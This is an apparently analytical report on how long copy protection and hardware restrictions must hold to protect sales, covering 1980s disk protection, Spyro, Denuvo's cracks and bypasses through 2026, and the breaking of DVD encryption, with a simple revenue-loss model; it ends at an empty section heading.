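# How Long a Hardware Restriction Has to Hold: Sales Windows, Consoles, Discs, Graphics Cards and AI Chips

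## What it means for a restriction to hold long enough

A hardware restriction is a limit that a device itself enforces on what its owner can do with it. For example, some game consoles run only programs their maker has approved, some disc players decrypt films only on the studios' terms, and Nvidia made some graphics cards slower at mining cryptocurrency. Companies have mostly used such limits to protect sales. More recently, researchers and policymakers have proposed them for AI chips, for instance to check which country an exported chip is in. People attack these limits, some for money and many as a hobby, and given enough time they usually break them.

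Whether a defeated lock counts as a failure depends on the standard. A strict standard requires that nobody ever defeat it, while a looser one requires only that it hold until defeat no longer matters much. Armies apply the looser standard to the hour of an attack, which has to stay secret only until the attack begins. Sellers of games and films have often reasoned the same way, because most of the money from a title arrives early. A publisher whose game sells for three months loses little when free copies appear in the sixth. But the looser standard depends on choosing the right period, which takes some care with terms.

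### Breaks, windows and shares

A break is a public defeat of a restriction. Different kinds of break can happen years apart, so each needs its own date. In a laboratory demonstration, a specialist shows that the restriction can be defeated under conditions few owners could reproduce. A partial bypass defeats only part of the restriction, or works only on some models or for a while. A mass-usable method is one that ordinary owners can apply.

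Partial bypasses are easy to mistake for complete ones, and designers of copy protection have exploited this. Scott Cronce managed copy protection from 1985 to 1987 at Disclone, which duplicated disks for the game publisher Electronic Arts. In *Interview with Scott Cronce* (Aycock, 2020), he says designers learned to delay the effect of a failed check, so that a copied game would start normally but later crash or become impossible to finish. Crackers, who strip protection out of software, seldom played the games they cracked, so weeks could pass before anyone noticed that a crack was bad. Dating the break from the first announced crack could therefore put it weeks too early.

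Which date counts also depends on what the lock protects. With music and films, one successful attack is enough. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, a paper on copy protection for music CDs, points out that a single unprotected copy on a file-sharing network is available to the whole world, and nobody who downloads it has to attack anything. Modifying one console doesn't change any others, so each owner who wants to run copied games has to apply the method. For consoles, the date that counts is therefore usually when a mass-usable method appeared.

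Time to break is the time from a product's release to a specified kind of break. The commercial window is the period after release in which the product earns most of its revenue. The protected share is the fraction of lifetime sales made before the break. The displacement rate is the fraction of sales the vendor loses in each period once a working bypass is available.

### What a break costs

Let F(T) be the share of its lifetime sales that a product has made by time T, on the sales curve it would follow if nobody ever broke the lock. Let d be the displacement rate. A break at time T leaves the earlier sales alone and removes a fraction d of everything after it. As a fraction of lifetime revenue,

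loss = d × (1 − F(T))

Suppose a hypothetical game would earn $50 million over its life if its protection held, with 10 percent of that coming in the first week and 90 percent by the end of the first year. Suppose also that a working crack costs the publisher a fifth of all later sales. A crack after one week would cost 18 percent of lifetime revenue (0.2 × 0.9), or $9 million. A crack after a year would cost 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1), or $1 million. Preventing a crack for the 51 weeks in between is therefore worth $8 million to the publisher, and preventing one forever after that would be worth only $1 million more.

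If the protection had failed on the day of release, the publisher would have lost the full fraction d, here $10 million. A lock that holds until T saves d × F(T), which is a proportion F(T) of the avoidable loss. The protected share therefore measures how much of its possible benefit a lock delivered, whatever the value of d. This is useful because sales figures are much easier to find than displacement rates. But the protected share doesn't show whether the lock was worth building. With a d of 1 percent, the lock that lasted a year still has a protected share of 90 percent, but it saves only $450,000.

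Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy about the encryption on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, closely anticipates this arithmetic. It models the encryption as a contest between the studios and an attacker. The value of protecting a disc decays exponentially after release, with time constant L. The attacker breaks into a new player every C days on average, and once the attacker uses that player to release films, the studios can shut it out of future discs. If both sides play optimally, the studios keep roughly C/(C + L) of what perfect protection would have earned them. The loss formula gives the same fraction as the average protected share if sales decay exponentially and breaks arrive at random with mean time C.

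The author guessed that C would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months. If C is four weeks and L is twelve, the studios keep a quarter. A reader objected that no title on the current top-ten DVD chart had been there more than five weeks, and put L at two or three weeks. With L at three weeks and C unchanged, the studios keep 57 percent. The two results differ only because of the guess about how fast discs stop selling, and the author admitted to having no good data on that.

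The loss formula assumes that d stays constant after the break and that early and late buyers are equally tempted by a free copy. Both assumptions are doubtful. More likely, d rises as a method passes from specialists to ordinary owners, though it can rise quickly. Edlin's 1984 essay *Publishers vs. Pirates* described how one cracker could use electronic bulletin boards to spread a method across the United States in hours. Fans who pay full price in the first week may be less tempted than people who were waiting for a discount, in which case an early break costs less than the formula implies. Edlin also suspected that most people who copied a program had never been likely to buy it, so d may be small throughout.

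The other assumption is that the lock itself does not change the sales curve, so the formula counts the cost of a break but not the sales lost to the lock. Edlin, who sold a word processor without copy protection, thought that protection reduced both theft and sales, because some customers boycotted programs they could not back up. The Princeton researchers had a similar complaint. They could not play their own HD-DVDs on their computers, because the encryption rules did not allow their video cards. If such annoyances lose more revenue than the lock saves, protection has negative value and a rational studio leaves it off.

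### The console's clock and the game's clock

A console or disc player sells for years, while each title for it sells mostly within weeks. Marchand (2016), in *The power of an installed base to combat lifecycle decline*, found that a new console generation arrives about every six years, while sales of a typical game fall rapidly after several weeks. Film sales also fall quickly, both in cinemas and on DVD. Dodd (2001), in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, estimated that a game makes 30 to 50 percent of its total sales in the first two months. Since console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn their money on games, a console's lock mainly protects game sales, including sales of games not yet made when the console ships.

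That makes a single date misleading. Suppose that three years into a console's life, someone publishes an easy way to break the restriction, and the maker can't fix the flaw. A game from the first year has already made nearly all its sales, so its protected share is close to 100 percent. Every game released after the break has a protected share of zero. For the console as a whole, what matters is the share of its lifetime game sales made before the break.

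The late years can account for much of that figure, because the installed base, or the number of consoles in use, is then near its peak. Marchand found that games tend to sell worse as a console generation ages, but that online multiplayer features offset the decline. *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3*, released late in the Xbox 360's life in 2011, sold about 8.1 million copies for that console in the United States, compared with 7.7 million for *Modern Warfare 2*, released in 2009.

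If the maker can restore the lock for new releases, a break mostly hurts titles already on sale, so the lock needs to hold for only weeks at a time. *Re: DMCA Crypto Software* (Nomen Nescio, 2003), an anonymous post to a cryptography mailing list, applied this reasoning to a proposed disc scheme in which each new film could carry updated defences. Attackers would eventually break the protection on older films, but each new film would have a limited protected period, "the window in which profitability was possible". The post did not specify whether that period would last weeks, months or years. TechSpot similarly describes Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, as essentially a stopgap for launch-window sales.

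### Delay as a goal in the 1980s

The idea is older than any of these discs. Publishers of home computer games were already working with it by the early 1980s, when games came on floppy disks that any customer's machine could copy. Their protection was similar to a hardware restriction but not strictly one, because the check was in the program and the odd format of the disk, though the best schemes also exploited things the computer's own disk drive could not do.

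The games historian Jimmy Maher traces the contest between publishers and pirates in *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016). Microsoft put one of the first notable copy-protection schemes on its *Adventure*, released in late 1979 for Radio Shack's TRS-80 computer, and the magazine *Byte* called the game a nightmare for the software pirate. An Australian teenager had a working copy after about two days. Publishers did little better over the next decade, even after small specialist firms began to sell ready-made protection. By Maher's account, few schemes lasted much more than a day or two, and the best a publisher could usually achieve was a delay of a few weeks or months. Some publishers concluded that simple protection against casual copying was enough. Others kept escalating, which occasionally caused problems for their customers. One popular scheme for the Commodore 64 strained the disk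 drive so much that slightly misaligned drives could not load the game.

The major exception was *Dungeon Master*, which the developer FTL released for the Atari ST on 15 December 1987. Its disks carried marks that the ST's drive could read but not write, so a straight copy never worked. Crackers instead had to remove the checks from the program, but FTL had scattered them widely and delayed their effects. Successive cracks circulated, but each failed after a period of play, and a complete one took more than a year.

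Doug Bell, who wrote *Dungeon Master* and the software side of its protection, recalled two decades later in *DM copy protection* (Bell, 2008) that crackers defeated most games of the time within a week of release. Probably fewer than 1 percent survived two weeks, by his account. Bell had expected *Dungeon Master* to be cracked too and reckoned, as the loss formula does, that the longer it held out, the less damage the break would do.

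Maher reasons that after a year the sales window of any computer game must be closing. He is probably right, but neither account gives a sales curve, and Bell describes the game as a best-seller on several kinds of computer over two years, so it may have sold substantially after the crack. The displacement rate is even harder to estimate. FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs, by Bell's estimate ten times the reach of any other game on any platform, and Bell took this as proof that people who claimed they would never pay did pay when they had to. Players on the forum where the remarks appeared had other explanations, which the sales of a single hit can't separate from Bell's: the game cost less than most others on the shelf, and nothing else on the machine was as good.

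### Who set the standard, and when

Every restriction that is eventually broken has protected some share of sales first. Someone who chooses the sales window after the break can always pick one that ended just before it, and by that standard every restriction held long enough. The claim therefore means much more when the vendor named the period in advance.

The evidence from the 1980s is mixed. *The Wizard Inside The Machine*, Time's cover story from April 1984, reported that some software companies "plot profits around the safeguards" and saw sales fall off quickly once pirates had cracked the codes. This is good evidence that some companies planned on a temporary lock, because the magazine was describing current practice, but it named no company and gave no length of time. Bell's statement is more specific, but it came twenty years later, from someone explaining a success. The design lends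 it some support. Bell recalls assuming that attackers would have professional debugging equipment and spending a couple of weeks on many overlapping checks, which makes most sense as an attempt to delay attackers.

The same question applies to the locks on later games, discs, consoles and graphics cards. Did the vendor say beforehand how long the lock had to last, or did the vendor's defenders or outside observers supply the standard after it was broken? For AI chips, the equivalent period is the governance window, which is how long a restriction must hold to achieve its stated public purpose. Owners write the chips off over a few years, but no sales curve determines the length of that window, so whoever proposes the restriction has to state it.

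## Copy protection on games: Spyro in 2000 and Denuvo since 2014

The two protections in this section are software, not hardware restrictions. *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a PlayStation game from 2000, checked its own code for tampering, and publishers build Denuvo into PC games for much the same purpose. They belong in this report because their makers said openly that they were trying to delay piracy, and because an economist has since estimated how much revenue that delay saves.

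### Two months for Spyro

Insomniac Games developed the Spyro series for Sony's PlayStation. The 1999 instalment, *Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage*, had good copy protection, but pirates cracked it in a little over a week. For the next game, Insomniac programmer Gavin Dodd added a second layer. The existing copy protection checked that the game was running from an original disc. The new layer, which he called crack protection, checked whether anyone had altered the game, so removing the disc check would trigger it.

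By Dodd's account, the team assumed from the beginning that someone would crack the game, and set out to "slow the pirates down for as long as possible". They therefore designed much of the protection to waste crackers' time. When the game detected a change, it quietly took away eggs and gems that players needed to open later levels, or crashed in odd ways, rather than stopping outright. The European version also switched languages at random. As with the delayed checks of the 1980s, crackers more than once released faulty cracks that they thought were finished.

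He also wanted fewer people to be able and willing to crack the game. Cracking is a hobby, and hobbyists who get bored may give up. He admitted that this could backfire, since hard protection is more fun to beat and being first to crack a game brings more prestige if it has gone uncracked for a while. Paradox, the group that eventually cracked the game, thanked the programmers for adding such interesting protection.

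A working crack took just over two months to appear. The European version and its crack each came out a month after the American ones, so that version also went uncracked for about two months. If the American version had been cracked as quickly as *Spyro 2*, Europeans could have had pirated copies about three weeks before the game reached their shops.

Dodd's range of 30 to 50 percent for the share of sales made in the first two months came from other games. *Spyro 2* made about half of its sales up to December 2000 in its first two months. That is probably a little high as a share of lifetime sales, because it leaves out sales after 2000. *Syphon Filter*, which came out in the middle of the year and so missed the holiday season at launch, made 30 percent. If *Year of the Dragon* followed the same pattern, at least half of its sales came after the crack. The protection therefore covered only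 part of the commercial window, though several times as much as a week would have.

The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, slightly less than 2 percent of the programming time in the budget. It also meant that preparing a test disc took three hours instead of two, and that Dodd had to debug protected versions himself. The testers needed a separate plan, because the effects of the protection looked just like bugs, and if it triggered by mistake it would ruin the game for a paying customer. But if 30 percent of lifetime sales fell between the end of the first week and the end of the second month, and a crack would have displaced only 5 percent of them, the extra delay would have saved 1.5 percent of the game's lifetime revenue. For a big seller, that must be far more than a month of a programmer's salary. Dodd had no figure for displacement and called the effect on piracy extremely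 difficult to measure. His evidence that the work had been worthwhile was mostly the confusion on copying forums, where people wasted discs and blamed the cracking groups.

He also remarked that crackers could defeat a standard protection scheme in less than a day, but there were only so many of them, so every game that took weeks to crack made the others wait longer. If he is right, the time it takes to break a protection scheme depends on how many skilled attackers there are and what else they are working on, as well as on how good the scheme is.

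### Denuvo's "initial sales window"

Denuvo is an Austrian company that now belongs to the security firm Irdeto. Its Anti-Tamper product, also commonly called Denuvo, first appeared in 2014 in Electronic Arts' *FIFA 15*. Online stores such as Steam already check whether a player has bought a game, and Denuvo makes it hard to remove that check or fake its result.

In January 2016, people were asking whether game piracy was finished. *Just Cause 3*, which Denuvo protected, had been on sale for six weeks without a working crack, and the founder of 3DM, a well-known Chinese cracking group, had said publicly that the group's cracker nearly gave up on it. Even then, Denuvo's director of sales and marketing, Thomas Goebl, expected that some group would eventually find a crack or bypass for every game. "Our goal is to secure the initial sales window", he told Futter (2016) in an interview for *Game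 Piracy Isn’t Dead, But It Is On Life Support*, meaning the first weeks after release.

This is about as close as a vendor comes to setting the standard in advance, though crackers had already beaten *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, and "the first weeks" could mean two weeks or ten. How long the protection on *Dragon Age* held also depends on which crack is counted. The first appeared after five weeks but worked only with Windows 7 and certain Intel processors. A crack for all processors and versions of Windows took ten months and came from a different group. Other early cracks were worse. Pirated copies of *Mad Max*, for example, threw players out of the game when they opened the minimap.

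Later in 2016, the publisher Bethesda removed Denuvo from its shooter *Doom*, some months after pirates had cracked the game. According to Kotaku's *Pirates Say They Have Cracked Resident Evil 7 In Record Time*, a Denuvo representative said the protection had "accomplished its purpose" by keeping the game safe in "the initial sales window". The wording matches Goebl's, which suggests the company had a settled position. The statement is weaker evidence about *Doom* itself, because the game had already been cracked and the representative could hardly have said anything else without admitting failure.

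That position became harder to defend in January 2017, when a group cracked *Resident Evil 7* five days after release, the first time a Denuvo game had been cracked within a week. PCGamesN's *Denuvo respond to Resident Evil 7 being cracked in a week* (2017) quotes Goebl as saying that Denuvo had always sold its product as "hard to crack, not as uncrackable". He argued that even a few days had made a difference, because pirates crack every unprotected game on the day of release. He was probably right, but a year earlier the goal had been to secure the first weeks, and if any delay counts as a success, the product fails only when a game is cracked on its first day.

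Goebl said that Denuvo had no deals to refund publishers whose games were cracked early, although some players assumed it did. A refund clause would have forced the company to specify in writing how long its protection had to last.

### What Volckmann measured

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*, 2024), William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to estimate the value of delay. The paper covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

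Crackers broke the protection on some of these games within days, on others after months, and on many not at all. Volckmann treated the timing as random, as TechSpot notes. If it was random, the games still uncracked in a given week show what the cracked ones would otherwise have earned. The method also needs weekly sales figures, which publishers seldom release. He instead combined the number of new Steam reviews with the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He used player counts only for single-player games.

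On average, a game lost about 19 percent of its revenue in each week after a crack became available. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss in total revenue at about 20 percent if the crack appeared in the release week, 5 percent if it appeared after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. They might even gain by removing it, because some customers refuse to buy games that have it.

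Accounts of the study disagree about what two other figures measure, a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* describes them as the revenue that games lose over twelve weeks once they have been cracked. TechSpot describes the 15 percent as the share of revenue that Denuvo protected, averaged over the whole sample. TechSpot's version fits the other results better. If perfect protection saves 20 percent of revenue, a mean saving of 15 percent implies that games kept about 75 percent of that benefit on average, and a median saving of 20 percent implies that at least half of them kept nearly all of it. Both figures would be expected if Denuvo usually lasted through the first twelve weeks, as KitGuru reports it did, and a minority of games were cracked early and lost most of the benefit.

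### The sales curve behind the numbers

With a displacement rate of 20 percent, the loss formula from the previous section turns these results into a sales curve. For a crack after six weeks,

0.05 = 0.20 × (1 − F), so F = 0.75

The average game had made three quarters of its revenue by week six, which is consistent with weekly sales halving every three weeks. At that rate, a game makes 21 percent of its revenue in the first week and 94 percent by the end of week twelve. A crack after twelve weeks would then cost 1.25 percent of revenue, close to Volckmann's near-zero result.

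The same curve gives a rough estimate of the share of sales that copy protection covered for the games above. Five days of protection for *Resident Evil 7* would have covered about 15 percent of sales and saved 3 percent of revenue, out of a possible 20 percent. These figures may be somewhat low, because sales of big games are more concentrated in the first few days than a smooth curve allows. *Dragon Age: Inquisition* would have made about 68 percent of its sales before the partial crack at five weeks, and nearly all of them before the full crack at ten months.

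But the curve is much steeper than Dodd's, with 87 percent of sales in the first two months instead of 30 to 50 percent. Console games in 2000 and PC games on Steam may have sold differently, or the displacement rate may change over time. heise online reports that the gap between cracked and uncracked games narrowed with each week after release, which is hard to reconcile with a constant 20 percent. If people who buy after week six are only half as likely to switch to a free copy, then d for those sales is 10 percent, and a loss of 5 percent means that half of the revenue was still to come. Volckmann's reported losses are therefore compatible with very different sales curves. A late crack may do little harm because hardly anyone is still buying, or because few of the many people still buying would switch to a free copy.

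It is also not entirely clear what the losses are a share of. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* and heise online both describe the 20 percent as a loss of revenue over the first twelve weeks. If the total stops at week twelve, a crack in week thirteen causes no loss by definition. This hardly matters if revenue after that point is negligible, as KitGuru and heise online both say. But that is a claim about late sales, for which reviews and player counts are the least reliable measures.

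### Proxies, luck and the missing price

Steam accepts reviews only from people who have the game in their account, so pirates do not inflate the count. But enthusiasts who buy in the first week probably review more often than people who buy in a sale a year later, and if so, reviews fall faster than sales. An anonymous reader notes in *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks*, an online discussion of the study, that new reviews overstate the fall in revenue according to the paper itself. Discounts cause an error in the opposite direction. A copy sold at 75 percent off counts as much in the reviews as one sold at full price, so late reviews represent less money than early ones, and the two errors may not cancel.

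Reviews may also reflect players' opinions of the protection itself. *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research at the school suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. That does not bias a comparison in which every game has Denuvo. But a crack could bias the comparison if it set off new complaints, say from paying customers who learn that pirates have a version that runs better. The extra reviews would then hide part of the lost sales.

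Player counts have a different weakness. They show how many people are playing in a given week, which is a poor measure of how many bought the game that week, because people keep playing a long game for months after sales have stopped.

The assumption that cracks arrive at random matters more, because the whole comparison depends on it. Volckmann checked it and found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a game would be cracked. According to TechSpot, neither did popularity or genre. But few games were cracked early, so even a fairly strong preference among crackers could go unnoticed. The anonymous reader counted 18 games cracked within two weeks, after first writing 7, and complained that the figure for a crack at release is extrapolated from them. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that the finding applies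 only if cracking groups are interested in the game, and their interest is surely not random. If they prefer heavily advertised games, and such games sell especially fast at launch and then drop off, sales of the cracked games would have fallen more steeply than the others even without piracy, and the estimate of d would be too high.

Another problem is that crack times depended heavily on when a game came out. According to Tom's Hardware, the first version of Denuvo lasted about a month, an upgrade then gave it roughly a year and a half of near immunity, and in 2017 cracks on release day became normal again. Another layer of protection in 2018 restored delays of weeks or months, until crackers caught up in 2019. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were working on cracking Denuvo, and most games stayed uncracked. These dates are rough, since pirates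 cracked *Doom* and *Inside* in 2016, during the supposed immunity. But it is clear that games with early cracks mostly come from different years than games without. Steam's customers, prices and competitors also changed over those years. This pattern partly helps Volckmann, because the date of a Denuvo upgrade has nothing to do with the quality of a particular game. His case would be stronger if he had compared only games from the same period, but it is not clear from the published accounts whether he did.

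The best available estimate is still a loss of around 20 percent from an early crack. This figure is plausible but imprecise, and the finding that earlier cracks cause larger losses is much more reliable than the percentages.

A publisher could not decide whether to buy Denuvo from this estimate alone, even if it were exact. Every game in the study had Denuvo, and the study compares those whose protection held with those whose protection was cracked. It therefore cannot measure the sales lost to customers who avoided games because of Denuvo, or the cost of adding it to a game in the last months before release. Many players blame Denuvo for stuttering and lower frame rates, which the company denies. Edlin also worried about boycotts in 1984.

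The study also leaves out Denuvo's price. According to Tom's Hardware, some reports mention monthly charges and charges for each activation. For a hypothetical PC game that would earn $50 million with perfect protection, an average saving of 15 percent is worth $7.5 million, so Denuvo pays for itself if its fees and the revenue from lost customers total less than that. On the steep curve, protection after week twelve is worth at most $625,000 in total, which monthly fees could soon exceed.

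Publishers' practice fits this only partly. TechSpot names Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix among those that remove Denuvo some months after launch. KitGuru puts the usual delay at around a year, about four times as long as Volckmann recommends. The fees may be low or paid up front, or publishers may be slow to remove the software. But publishers have the weekly sales figures that Volckmann lacked, and they may see more revenue after week twelve than reviews suggest.

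### The bypasses of 2026

Until late 2025, each game needed its own full crack, which altered the game to remove or disable Denuvo, and very few people could make one. In December 2025, a collective called MKDev published a proof-of-concept bypass for *Persona 5 Royal* that left the game almost untouched. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath Windows, to trick Denuvo's checks. Others soon adapted it to more games, and the most productive group called itself DenuvOwO. By the end of March 2026, pirates had obtained *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release and *Crimson Desert* on its release day.

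This clearly failed Goebl's 2016 standard. It also failed his 2017 standard, because a protected game was now pirated on the first day, just as an unprotected one would be.

The damage may still have been less than 20 percent of revenue, because users of the bypass have to switch off several of Windows' security features and let an anonymous programmer's code run with more power over the computer than Windows itself has. Tom's Hardware warned that a bug in that code could expose hundreds of thousands of machines. Repackers, who compress pirated games and pass them on, at first refused to carry these releases and accepted them only after an improved version dropped the most drastic requirement. A community guide made the procedure manageable for ordinary owners, so it counts as a mass-usable method, though cautious people would avoid it.

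The loss formula can account for this with two displacement rates. Suppose a bypass available from the first day displaces 5 percent of sales, and a full crack after six weeks raises this to 20 percent. On the steep curve, the publisher loses 5 percent of the 75 percent of revenue that comes before the crack and 20 percent of the remaining 25 percent, or 8.75 percent in all. It would have lost 5 percent without the bypass, and 20 percent with a full crack on the first day. The 5 percent rate for the bypass is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

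Irdeto promised a new version to counter the bypass. According to TechSpot, the company said this version would not need the same deep access to the computer as the bypass and would not slow games down. One later release, *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, took a few days to crack, while others had taken hours, apparently because its protection was stronger. Three days would cover about 9 percent of sales on the steep curve.

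Full cracks were speeding up too. voices38, one of the two people who had kept working on Denuvo through the years when few cracks appeared, released five in a single day in September 2026. These cracks need no change to Windows' security settings, which made them popular. They covered old games such as *FIFA 20* and several from 2026, including *Resident Evil Requiem* and *007 First Light*, so players who had avoided the bypass had to wait only months for a safer crack.

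On September 14, Denuvo sued voices38, a game cracker whose identity it did not know, in a federal court in California. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, Denuvo owns no rights in the 26 games listed in the complaint, so it cannot sue for copyright infringement. It relies instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing digital locks and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. The company asked for damages and for an order covering all games with its protection, including future ones. The suit appears to be its first against a cracker in an American court.

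The lawsuit affected somebody else first. DenuvOwO, which had released more than 60 games by then, reportedly disbanded on September 27 because of it. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, doubts that this will stop people from bypassing Denuvo. A forum user suspected that every release contained the source code of the bypass, which would let others take over easily. Another group, RUNE, could by then also defeat Denuvo combined with VMProtect, a tool that disguises a program's code.

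Denuvo has so far failed to identify voices38. It first asked Reddit, Discord and Valve, which runs Steam, informally for account details. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Reveals Crypto Transactions* reports that Reddit and Valve cited their privacy policies and that Discord did not reply. The court approved subpoenas on October 16. Discord then produced a record of a deleted user with no contact details, and Reddit sent eleven objections and no data. Valve handed over records for seven Steam accounts. The billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to countries from Brazil to Kazakhstan. Someone had deleted one of these accounts on the day the court approved the subpoenas. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that Denuvo asked for another 90 days in November. Meanwhile,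 voices38 had written on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal", and released cracks of *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

The lawsuit makes most sense as an attempt to reduce the number of people who try to break the protection, as Dodd tried to do by making the work tedious. For years, two people did nearly all the work on full cracks, so stopping one of them could have added months to the time it took to crack each new game. Stopping one person would have less effect on the bypass, because one published method works on many games and others can continue it after its authors quit.

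### Why sales totals don't settle it

It is hard to tell from a game's sales how much a bypass reduced them. *Resident Evil Requiem*, which was bypassed within hours, could have sold well and still lost sales to the bypass, while another game could sell badly for unrelated reasons. At a displacement rate of 20 percent, a game that sells four million copies on PC would have sold five million with the lock intact, but its publisher could announce only the four million. Sales often differ by far more than that from one game to the next, even within a series, because of reviews, marketing, competition and the time of year. Publishers also tend to announce totals for all platforms together, and a Windows bypass doesn't affect the console versions. If half of a game's sales are on consoles, a 20 percent loss on PC reduces the total by only 10 percent.

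A useful test needs an estimate of what the same game would have sold without the bypass. One method compares a game's weekly PC and console sales before and after the PC version's protection is broken. This works best when the break comes some weeks after release, because a bypass on the first day leaves no earlier period for comparison. Volckmann's method uses similar games whose protection is still intact. The spread of the bypass made this harder because it left few new Denuvo games uncracked. Games whose protection lasts a few weeks under Irdeto's newer versions could serve as the comparison, if there are enough of them.

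## DVD encryption, broken before sales peaked

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the encryption on DVDs, is a hardware restriction in the strict sense, because players and disc drives enforce it. Attackers broke it less than three years after the format launched, and the studios sold almost all their DVDs after that.

### Keys, licences and a shared secret

In the mid-1990s, film studios were preparing to move from videotape to digital discs, and they worried about piracy because digital copies, unlike tape copies, lose no quality. The electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba proposed CSS in 1996 and the studios adopted it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

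Studios can use CSS to scramble a film so that only a device with the right keys can unscramble it. Some keys are on the disc and others are in the player. A computer's disc drive also stays locked until it has authenticated the playing software. Manufacturers obtained player keys by signing a licence, which cost little more than an administrative fee. In return, they had to keep the keys secret and could not build players with a digital output usable for copying. The DVD Copy Control Association, a body run by the film, electronics and computer industries, took over the licensing in 1999.

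The keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. The system's security also depended on "the secrecy of its Keys and Algorithms", according to specifications quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009). Hundreds of companies eventually held that secret, and many built it into products that anyone could buy and take apart.

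### DeCSS

DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996 and in the United States in March 1997. In late September 1999, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms worked out the encryption algorithm and keys from a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that copied the unscrambled film to a computer's hard drive, and Johansen put it on his website. The studios knew about it by October. The encryption had therefore lasted about two and a half years from the American launch and just under three from the Japanese one.

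DeCSS ran on Windows and took seconds to download, so from the start large numbers of people could use it to copy a DVD to their own computer. Making that copy easy to share took more work.

The studios could not fix the encryption, because discs with a new scheme would not have played on existing players. The New York court compared DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination of a bank vault, but noted that changing the encryption scheme would be much harder than resetting a combination.

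It would never be cheaper than it was then, though. Widescreen Review's *DVD Video Continues On Fast Track In '99* (1999) put the number of players in use at 3 million. At that November's average price of about $300, they were worth about $900 million. Americans spent $153 billion on DVDs over the next eleven years, so replacing every player for free might have paid for itself if a new lock had saved the studios 1 or 2 percent of that. But the studios kept CSS. Manufacturers would have had to agree on a new scheme, shops would have had to stock incompatible discs just as the format was taking off, and somebody might have broken the new scheme too.

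### Less than 1 percent

The table shows how much American consumers spent on buying and renting DVDs. The annual figures come from the Digital Entertainment Group (DEG), the industry's trade body, as reported in Digital TV News' *DEG Releases Year-End 2010 Home Entertainment Report* (2011).

| Year | Spending on DVDs ($ billion) | Share of the 1999–2010 total reached by year's end |
|---|---|---|
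| 1999 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 2001 | 5.3 | 6% |
| 2002 | 8.6 | 11% |
| 2003 | 13.1 | 20% |
| 2004 | 16.7 | 31% |
| 2005 | 18.9 | 43% |
| 2006 | 20.2 | 56% |
| 2007 | 19.7 | 69% |
| 2008 | 18.4 | 81% |
| 2009 | 15.8 | 91% |
| 2010 | 14.0 | 100% |

Disc shipments give a more direct estimate of the protected share. The trade body counted just over 110 million discs in the week of 7 October 1999 and more than 12.5 billion by the end of 2010, which makes the protected share about 0.9 percent. The early count may be too high. Three months later, in Widescreen Review's *DVD-Video Hailed As Most Successful Consumer Electronics Product Launch Ever* (2000), the same group reported 130 million discs since launch, almost 50 million of them in the last quarter of 1999. That leaves about 80 million before DeCSS, or 0.6 percent. Sales after 2010 would lower both percentages.

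The spending figures are uncertain too. Fritz (2010) reported that DEG had lowered its estimates of total home entertainment spending for every year since 2001, which is why older articles give larger numbers. For example, Supermarket News' *DEG Reports Hi-Def Growth; Slight Decrease in Software Spending* puts American DVD spending in 2006 at $24.1 billion, with $16.6 billion for purchases and the rest for rentals. These uncertainties don't change the result much. A lock would have had to last about nine years from the American launch to cover half of the spending in the table, and nearly thirteen to cover 90 percent.

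CSS also failed to protect individual films during the weeks when they sold best, a central aim of its successor on Blu-ray. Every film released on DVD after October 1999 had a protected share of zero, as do games released for a console after it has been broken through a flaw its maker can't fix. The DVD became a huge success even though CSS failed almost completely by the standard of the commercial window.

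### "Casual users"

It is less clear that CSS failed by its designers' own standard. The stated purpose in its licence was to "provide reasonable security to the contents of DVD discs" and to protect films against unauthorized copying by consumers. The goals in the technical specifications, as the California court quoted them, were more modest. CSS was meant to stop "casual users" from copying discs and to make discs playable only on devices whose makers had accepted the licence.

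None of these statements specifies how long the encryption should last, even as loosely as Denuvo's "first weeks". The studios' behaviour suggests they wanted it to last much longer than it did. They sent letters to websites that posted DeCSS, and in January 2000 they sued.

The aim of stopping casual users from copying DVDs had no end date, so DeCSS did not necessarily defeat it. CSS could still have been effective in this sense in 2005 if most DVD owners did not copy their discs.

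### Why DVDs sold anyway

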